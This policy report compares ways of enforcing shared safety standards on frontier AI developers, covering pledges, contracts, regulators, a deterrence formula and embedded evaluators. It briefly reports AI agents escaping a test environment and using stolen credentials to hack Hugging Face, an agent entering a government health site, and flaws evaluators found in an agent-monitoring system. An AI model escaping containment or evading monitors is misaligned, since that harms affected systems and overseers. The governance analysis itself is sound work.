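# Enforcing shared safety standards among AI developers: binding firms directly or through governments

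## The two routes by which a safety standard can bind a developer

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Each has its own safety policy, and in the past few years they have also begun to accept common rules. A shared safety standard is a safety rule that applies in the same form to several competing developers. It might bar them from releasing a model that can break into well-defended computer networks until an outside organisation has tested its safeguards.

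People who agree on a safety standard can still disagree about who should enforce it. One route is to bind companies directly, through public pledges, contracts or membership of an industry body. The other is to bind governments, or persuade them to legislate, and have each government regulate the developers under its jurisdiction. The choice makes little difference until a developer breaks the standard and someone wants to respond.

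### Why rivals would want a common rule

A developer that holds back a finished model for two months of testing gives its rivals two months to win customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes this as a collective action problem and compares it to pollution. All the companies would do better if all cooperated, yet each believes it gains by defecting. Each therefore spends less on responsible development in order to move faster, and the industry can end up with less safety than even the companies would have preferred. The paper also notes that collective action problems between companies can be good for everyone else. For example, customers benefit when shops cannot agree to keep their prices up. Rivals' desire to coordinate is therefore not enough to justify letting them do so. The case for a shared safety standard also requires that the public loses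 from the race between developers.

Developers' own policies suggest that they do fear falling behind competitors. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a note on its policy for severe risks, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic went further in 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, gives the company's reasoning that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it thinks would itself be bad for safety. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science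 officer, made the same case to Time magazine, saying he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

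A company that wants to get out of an expensive promise has good reason to blame its rivals, so such explanations call for some caution. GovAI also reports that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, and that it promised to match a competitor's protections where those work better and cost about the same. Still, both policies show that a promise a developer makes alone is weak, because the developer can rewrite it.

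Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has long hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this works. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own firm, and he evidently doesn't think the effect is enough, because he also wants industry coordination and legislation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule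 that slows every company equally leaves the leader in front, which doesn't make it a bad rule but is a reason to look closely at who would run it.

### What the rules cover

Most of the rules under discussion start from a capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra duties begin. OpenAI uses two thresholds. As The Decoder explains, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, while a model at the "Critical" level needs them while it is still being developed. A shared standard would have to set the same threshold for every developer and specify how to measure whether a model has reached it.

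On testing, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluations that measure what a system can do, look for bad behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, or examine the company's own safety procedures. An external evaluator is an outside organisation that does any of this work. Security rules protect, among other things, a model's weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Incident rules require a developer to report when something has gone wrong. Australia had such an incident in 2026, when an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) got into a government health website. The Australian government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's briefing *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For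 Frontier AI* (2026).

### Five steps of enforcement

Enforcement sounds like a single act, but a good deal has to happen before anyone pays a fine. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, list four functions under rulemaking and enforcement: setting norms and standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. Their list has no separate entry for the ruling that someone broke the rule, or for the penalty. Designs differ a great deal on exactly those two points, so a different division is more useful for comparing them:

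1. Who writes the rule? The developers might, or a regulator, or a group of governments, or a standards body (an organisation that writes technical or management standards and usually cannot punish those who ignore them).
2. Who owes the duty? It may be the developer. It may also be a government that has promised other governments to impose the rule at home.
3. Who checks? Candidates include the developer's own staff, an external evaluator and a government inspector.
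4. Who decides that there was a breach? This could be a court, an arbitrator, a disciplinary panel or a regulator.
5. Who imposes the sanction? A sanction is whatever the developer loses when somebody establishes a breach: money, membership, market access or permission to operate.

Checking safeguards and deciding what to do about the results are often separate jobs. The Decoder reports that at OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, and then management decides. The same separation exists between companies. An external evaluator can report that a safeguard failed its test, but someone else must still decide whether the failure amounts to a breach.

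The evidence that reaches the decider may also be weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize test results much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results get noisier when testers move from a single model to several agents working together. NPR also found that evaluators have no uniform set of rules to rely on, deal with companies far more powerful than they are, and face possible conflicts of interest.

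Amodei's proposal deals with checking but leaves much of enforcement open. He wants every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents, and he compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison works up to a point, but a bank supervisor works for an authority that can also punish the bank. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei gives as an example, has no such authority behind it, so someone would have to add the two steps that follow checking.

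### Direct and government-mediated obligations

A direct obligation is a duty that a developer owes under an agreement it joined, and that others can enforce without the developer's government acting first. The answer at step two is therefore "the developer", and steps four and five can happen without a regulator or a new law. Enforcement may still involve a court, which is part of the state, but when one company sues another over a contract, the claimant starts the case and no ministry has to agree.

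A government-mediated obligation binds the developer only through a government's law or regulator. Often the government first promises other governments that it will impose the rule, then imposes it on the developer through domestic law. If the developer breaks the rule, the other governments can complain that their partner broke its promise, but they have no claim against the developer under that agreement.

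A standard can bind a developer by either route, whoever wrote it and whoever tests for compliance. Developers can draft a rule that a parliament later enacts word for word, and the same evaluator can run the same test under a contract or a statute. A politician's signature doesn't determine the route either. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Strictly speaking, a bare pledge of this sort falls short of a direct obligation, because nobody has the power to enforce it. It still makes sense to treat it as the weakest form of the direct route, since the developer makes the commitment itself, without a government imposing it.

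Many designs combine the two routes. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. In the text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. The developers among them also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting down the models they control. These commitments cover the first three steps fairly well, but the text contains almost nothing about who rules on a breach or what consequences follow, beyond a remark that "clear incentives" can encourage safety.

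France and the French developer Mistral AI both signed. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, but the United States did not, so it is unclear which national authority's standards those two companies have promised to meet.

Amodei's plan also combines the two routes. Anthropic voluntarily takes on embedded evaluators, and he calls on governments to require its competitors to do the same. His November essay outlines legislation with five elements, including risk assessment, auditing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. It also lists voluntary steps Anthropic has taken in the same direction.

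### Home governments and market governments

"Government" can mean either a developer's home government or a market government. The home government is that of the country where the developer is based. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) define the term similarly, by the location of the developer's headquarters. A market government can regulate a foreign developer because the developer sells in its country.

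Australia is putting itself in the position of a market government. In November 2026 it announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in the country, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman notes that the plan so far has no draft law, no starting date and no threshold for which companies or models it would cover. Many developers will have to deal with both kinds of government at once. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. (California is a state and the EU a union of countries, so "government" has to stretch in both directions.)

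A home government usually has more power over a developer, because the company's headquarters and senior staff are within its territory, but it may be less willing to use that power. Ho and colleagues observe that opponents of AI regulation already invoke national competitiveness, and they expect that this pressure may grow as AI advances. The government of a country where a foreign company sells its products has less to lose by being strict, but its power depends on the company wanting to sell there. Ho and colleagues also argue that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even within a country's own territory, since people can use AI products across borders and suffer from accidents that began elsewhere.

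### A case to compare the designs

Suppose three developers, one each in the United States, France and China, accept a rule against deploying any model above a set level of cyber capability until an external evaluator has tested its safeguards. The American developer trains a model above that level and releases it to customers while the evaluator is still testing. Nobody yet knows whether the safeguards would have passed. The case is invented, but the choice of developers is fairly realistic, since American companies, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu all accepted the Seoul commitments.

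If the three companies owe the duty directly, the French and Chinese developers can act themselves. Under a contract, they could go to a court or an arbitrator, and in a membership body they could ask for disciplinary proceedings. Under a bare pledge, they could do little more than complain in public. They could also expect the accused company to argue, along the lines of OpenAI's clause on competitors, that someone else was about to release something worse.

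Suppose instead that the three governments promised one another to impose the rule. The French developer has no claim on its American rival under that promise. It can complain to the French government, which can raise the matter with the US government, but only an American authority can act as the home regulator, ruling on the breach and punishing it under American law. If the US government wants an American model released first, it may not act on the complaint. France and China could still act as market governments and restrict the model in their territory, provided that their own law allows it and the developer sells there, but American customers could go on using it.

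### The designs in outline

In the final months of 2026, most of the available designs were tried or at least planned. In December King Charles presented AI principles that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had helped develop. The principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). In September OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models, though Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, stresses that the deal was not complete.

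Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. However, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that its reported model is FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory organisation, which works under a federal agency. On the government side, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

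| Design | Route | Who decides on a breach | Typical sanction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Direct, in its weakest form | Nobody with formal power | Loss of reputation | King Charles's AI principles |
| Contract | Direct | Court or arbitrator | Damages, or loss of the contract's benefits | OpenAI–Anthropic cross-testing (under negotiation in September 2026) |
| Membership body | Direct | The body itself | Fine or expulsion | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) |
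| Supervised self-regulation | Mixed | The body, with a government agency above it | Fine, suspension or expulsion | FINRA, for American brokers |
| National law | Government-mediated | Regulator or court | Fine, or loss of market access or permission to operate | Australia's frontier AI rules (planned) |
| Agreement between governments | Government-mediated | Usually each government, for its own developers | Whatever national law provides | Global agreement at the G20 (a British aim) |

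## What makes a developer comply: gain, detection and sanction

A sanction in a contract or a statute deters a developer only if the developer expects to suffer it. A huge fine that no regulator ever imposes may do less than a modest one that follows every breach. Economists who study crime and punishment compare what an offender gains with what it can expect to lose, and the same comparison works for AI developers. A breach pays if

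G > p × q × S + L

G is the developer's gain from the breach, such as sales from releasing a model before its rivals. p is the chance that somebody detects the breach, q is the chance that the enforcer then acts, and S is the sanction. L is the expected later loss from having to compete with companies that also skip their tests once they learn of the breach. The developer acts on its own estimate of each term, so if developers underestimate a regulator, it will catch some breaches that a more accurate estimate would have deterred.

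Whether a standard binds the developer directly or through a government affects all five terms, though it affects the gain, G, the least. Two extra months of sales are worth about the same whether a contract or a law forbids them. But a regulator may be able to cut the gain short by ordering the model off the market, whereas the parties to a private agreement would normally have to ask a court to do so. A market government can stop sales only in its own territory.

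Either route could be better at detecting violations. Developers can write an evaluator's access into a contract, and they know where their rivals might cut corners because they do the same work. But the evaluator gets only the access the developer agreed to. A government can compel a company to hand over documents, provided it knows what to ask for and employs people who understand them.

In principle, the direct route makes a sanction more likely once a violation is detected (a higher q), because any party with a claim can start proceedings. Rivals may still hold back from bringing a claim if they have broken the rule themselves or expect to need the same leniency later. Under the government-mediated route, a home government that wants its company to win can reduce the chance of a sanction to almost zero, however good the evidence is.

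Governments can impose a larger sanction (S). A developer will not sign a contract that could ruin it, but a legislature doesn't need the developer's signature and can threaten its permission to operate. The loss a developer suffers if its rivals stop complying in response to its breach (L) tends to be larger under a private agreement. Each member complies partly because it believes the others do, so one open breach can end the agreement, and a developer that values its rivals' restraint could lose it. When a law binds the rivals, they must keep complying whatever the offender does, unless their governments relax the rules in response.

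### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer with $60 billion in annual revenue would gain $2 billion by releasing a model early, and L is zero. Under a law, it risks a fine of 3% of annual revenue, the same percentage as the EU's ceiling for providers of general-purpose AI models. Under a contract, it has paid a $1 billion deposit, which it forfeits if it breaches the contract.

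| | Fine under a law | Deposit under a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction (S) | $1.8 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance of detection (p) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the enforcer acts (q) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected cost (p × q × S) | $0.45 billion | $0.72 billion |
| Sanction needed to deter | Above $8 billion | Above about $2.8 billion |

The breach is profitable under both the law and the contract. The contract deters more with a smaller sanction, but only because the example gives it a higher probability of detecting and punishing a breach. If the two columns swapped probabilities, the expected cost of the fine would rise to about $1.3 billion and that of the deposit would fall to $0.25 billion. The contract's probabilities are based on an evaluator with good access and an arbitrator who rules promptly, while the law's are based on a thinly staffed regulator and a hesitant government. In practice,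 the law could easily be the better enforced of the two.

A detection chance of 0.5 is plausible even for a product release, because outsiders can see the release but not whether the model was above the capability threshold. A developer that wants to release early also has an incentive to conclude that it wasn't.

Both sanctions are smaller than the gain, so the developer would come out ahead even if detection and action were certain. The $8 billion fine needed to deter it is more than 13% of its revenue. The $2.8 billion deposit is smaller, but the developer has to agree to pay it, and the companies most tempted to breach are the least likely to join. The result also depends on setting L, the developer's expected loss from its rivals' reaction, to zero. With these sanctions, the breach would no longer be profitable if that expected loss exceeded $1.55 billion under the law or $1.28 billion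 under the contract.

Ordering the model off the market would only slightly reduce the fine needed to deter a breach. Suppose the regulator could do so halfway through the early-release period, and sales were spread evenly. The developer would lose the remaining $1 billion of its gain, but only in the one case in four in which the regulator detects the breach and acts. The fine needed would fall from $8 billion to $7 billion.

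A fine may also be the wrong sanction altogether. The condition compares the penalty with the developer's gain and leaves out the harm to everyone else. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but damage on that scale would be several times the annual revenue of the developer in the example, which could never pay for it. Where a harm is irreversible, a fine comes too late even if the developer can pay. In such cases, it makes more sense to require permission before the dangerous step or to give someone the power to stop it. Fines are better suited to breaches that come before any harm, such as refusing an evaluator access or failing to file a report.

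The condition also treats a breach as a choice, but some of the worst incidents were not deliberate. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* recounts that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents got out of its test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI presumably didn't want this to happen. In such a case, G is the time and money a company saves by containing its agents less carefully, and the sanction has to make the extra care worthwhile.

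### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing used to mostly check what a developer had already claimed. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) similarly describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the evidence was mostly test results, observations of deployed models and information about safeguards. A reviewer in that position can find a weak argument, but will have trouble finding a problem that the company hasn't noticed or doesn't want to disclose.

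Embedded evaluators are supposed to inspect a developer's practices directly. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise that day. According to a passage of the essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. In the compliance condition, the pledge was an offer to raise p. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that a developer can take this step without coordinating with competitors.

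Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six employees of the outside evaluator METR had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It withholds its models' architecture from them because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on separate projects.

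OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms, which the blogger thezvi reviews in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, differ a good deal from one another and from METR's terms at Anthropic. METR's main task at OpenAI concerns a reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

| Evaluator and host | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
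| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow scope; Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to |
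| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

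The blogger concludes that these are valuable investigations by credible partners, which nobody forced OpenAI to accept, but that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The most serious gap for enforcement is that none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Finding a dangerous tendency in a model is important, but it doesn't by itself show that the company broke a rule.

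Other critics say the assessors get too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral party, but the terms come from Apollo's own announcement.) OpenAI replied, correctly, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and said it expects to deepen these relationships over time. But Altman had used the words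 "employee-like access", and employees can usually talk to their colleagues without needing approval.

Time also limits detection. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a longer exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, to which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. They still found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting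 its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits had not verified this. This suggests that even two escorted researchers can raise the probability of detection, p, if they can see the code.

### Whom an evaluator may tell

Detecting a violation does little for enforcement if the enforcer never learns of it. In that summer exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. METR's later terms at Anthropic are more generous, since Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents or its practices, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets,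 so the evaluators appear to have won some concessions.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows that an evaluator can know a fact without being able to use it. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This puts some pressure on OpenAI, but an arbitrator could hardly find a breach just because information is missing. A contract between developers would need to let the evaluator give unpublished evidence of a breach to the other parties, or at least to the arbitrator.

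A METR report on Anthropic from the autumn of 2026 illustrates that finding something is different from acting on it. METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, and an Anthropic co-founder described the work as separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's team had some disagreements about this, and Anthropic's redactions kept the team from giving more detailed estimates.

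Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, then compared the report with Anthropic's own safety policy. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her view that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed. This was her personal reading, and crossing a threshold isn't itself a breach. If Anthropic disagreed with her, METR could publish its view but do nothing more, so in the compliance condition p would be high and q would be zero.

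### Who pays

Most evaluators are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), though it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that, besides the difficulty over fees, an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether it will lose its business.

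METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses. It does accept free model access and tokens from them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer could therefore hurt METR by withdrawing these. This gives developers much less leverage than paying METR would, and METR could presumably survive the withdrawal, but it would lose the access that makes its work possible.

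Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises the problem of evaluators' independence more sharply. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test safeguards and assess model behaviour, and Anthropic pays for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators, as Clubic summarises them, include holding no stake in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic defends paying directly on the grounds that the work is urgent, and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

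Making audits compulsory wouldn't by itself stop developers from looking for undemanding auditors, so long as they still commission the audits. An Illinois law will leave that choice with them. From January 2028, it will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, wants governments to license evaluators because he expects those who depend on AI companies for revenue to "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would help, since an evaluator that could lose its licence would have a reason to risk displeasing a client. Pooled funding would go further, because the client would no longer control the evaluator's fee.

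### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator also depends on the cooperation of the company's staff, which a dispute at OpenAI has put in doubt. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had told him that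 he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI rejects this. Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in an open letter. It says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it remains committed to outside assessors. It gave no details of the violations, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

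Outsiders can't tell who is right from what the two sides have published. Both accounts could be partly right, since someone whose job is to brief an evaluator might well share more than a company's policy allows. Whoever is right, an employee who has watched OpenAI dismiss METR's main contact has a reason to say less to the next evaluator, which could make violations harder to detect. Balesni said some former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, though this account is second-hand and comes from a party to the dispute.

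The November terms may add to that reluctance. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that they can use an existing process to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Neither option helps an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews. A shared standard could require this and state clearly what employees may disclose. A company could then still punish a real leak, but would find it harder to punish an ordinary briefing by calling it a leak.

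### Government testers and regulators

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are government bodies that do similar testing without needing the developers' money. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits governments with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. This is the expertise that matters most for a rule about cyber capability, such as the one in the invented case of the three developers, and few nonprofits could match it.

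However, neither institute is a regulator, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with them as voluntary. A developer with something to hide can decline a test, just as it can decline to embed METR. The institutes differ from private evaluators mainly because they can report findings to ministers without publishing them. This is useful if the government wants to act. If it would rather see its own company win, it may not share the evidence, and other governments would have to trust its account or find a way to verify it.

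Regulators that can compel evidence don't need the developer's consent. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, Axios reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo meets, but to withhold awkward documents from the FTC it would have to contest the subpoena in court.

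Compulsion also has weaknesses as a means of detection. The FTC was looking for violations of consumer protection law, which may or may not overlap with breaches of a safety standard, and its subpoenas followed months of public reports about rogue agents. An investigator usually needs some reason for suspicion before knowing what to demand, whereas an evaluator working inside the company may come across a problem that nobody suspected. However, a public authority can take what it finds to court. California sued OpenAI in November, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, which the state still has to prove.

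The two kinds of checking may soon be combined. Axios also reported, citing one unnamed person, that the FTC would later send subpoenas to third-party organisations. It did not name them, but evaluators such as METR would be obvious candidates, since they hold records of what went wrong inside both companies. A confidentiality agreement does not normally block a subpoena. The FTC could therefore obtain evidence that its own staff would have struggled to find, and an evaluator with no power to punish anyone would have raised q as well as p. But developers that expect a regulator to obtain whatever they show METR have a reason to show it less, unless the law requires them to let evaluators in.

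## Public pledges and what they have bound developers to do

AI developers made five notable sets of public safety pledges between July 2023 and November 2026. Governments were involved in all of them, but the companies took on the duties themselves, so the pledges are examples of binding firms directly.

| Pledge | Who drew it up | Who owes the duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | The Biden administration and the companies | Developers | Nobody in particular |
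| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | The British and South Korean governments and the companies | Developers | Each company, with outside evaluators "as appropriate" |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) | An industry alliance guided by a ministry | Developers | The companies, through their own testing |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | The Trump administration and six companies | Developers | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
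| Paris Declaration, or Paris call (November 2026) | Governments and companies | Developers and governments | Independent experts |

The table has no columns for the last two steps of enforcement, ruling on a breach and penalizing it, because none of the five pledges provides for either. Outsiders can accuse a company of breaking its promise, and in the United States a regulator may sometimes be able to punish the company for it. Whether either succeeds depends largely on how clear the promise was.

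### The 2023 commitments and their scores

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven leading developers to accept eight voluntary commitments, and more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models with red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly what the models can and cannot do.

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded the companies on a detailed marking scheme. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six best performers, each with at least 60%, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Forum members are also among the richest and most closely watched AI companies, so their scores are weak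 evidence that joining makes a company behave better.

The graders had only public information, so the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct, and OpenAI's 83% doesn't show that it kept 83% of its promises. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't publicize it gets a low mark. Apple, which is known for secrecy, may therefore be doing more than its score suggests. A company could also get a high mark by publishing an impressive policy and then ignoring it.

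The paper attributes much of this uncertainty to the design of the commitments. Nobody set up a way to monitor the companies' actions or report them to the public, and the wording was often too vague to establish what a company had to do to satisfy a commitment. Both faults were avoidable. The White House did some of what the paper recommends when it obtained a separate set of promises on image-based sexual abuse in 2024.

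### Seoul: a common duty to set your own threshold

On 21 May 2024 the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced that sixteen companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, celebrating that companies from so many parts of the world were "all agreeing to the same commitments". The commitments went further than the 2023 pledge. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain what the company would do on reaching them. In the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

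However, the commitments require companies to set thresholds but not to set the same ones, so they fall short of a shared safety standard. One company could set its cyber threshold at a model that finds unknown software flaws without help, another at a model that can shut down a power grid, and both would be keeping their word. Companies are supposed to set thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but each company decides when that is. Thresholds should also align with international agreements that the home government has joined, so a future treaty could, at least on paper, tighten the pledge without anyone renegotiating it.

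The promises about outside scrutiny are just as loose. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations, again as appropriate, and must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether they follow their frameworks. A company could comply by saying that outsiders play no part. It may also withhold information from the public if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, though it should share more detail with trusted actors such as its home government.

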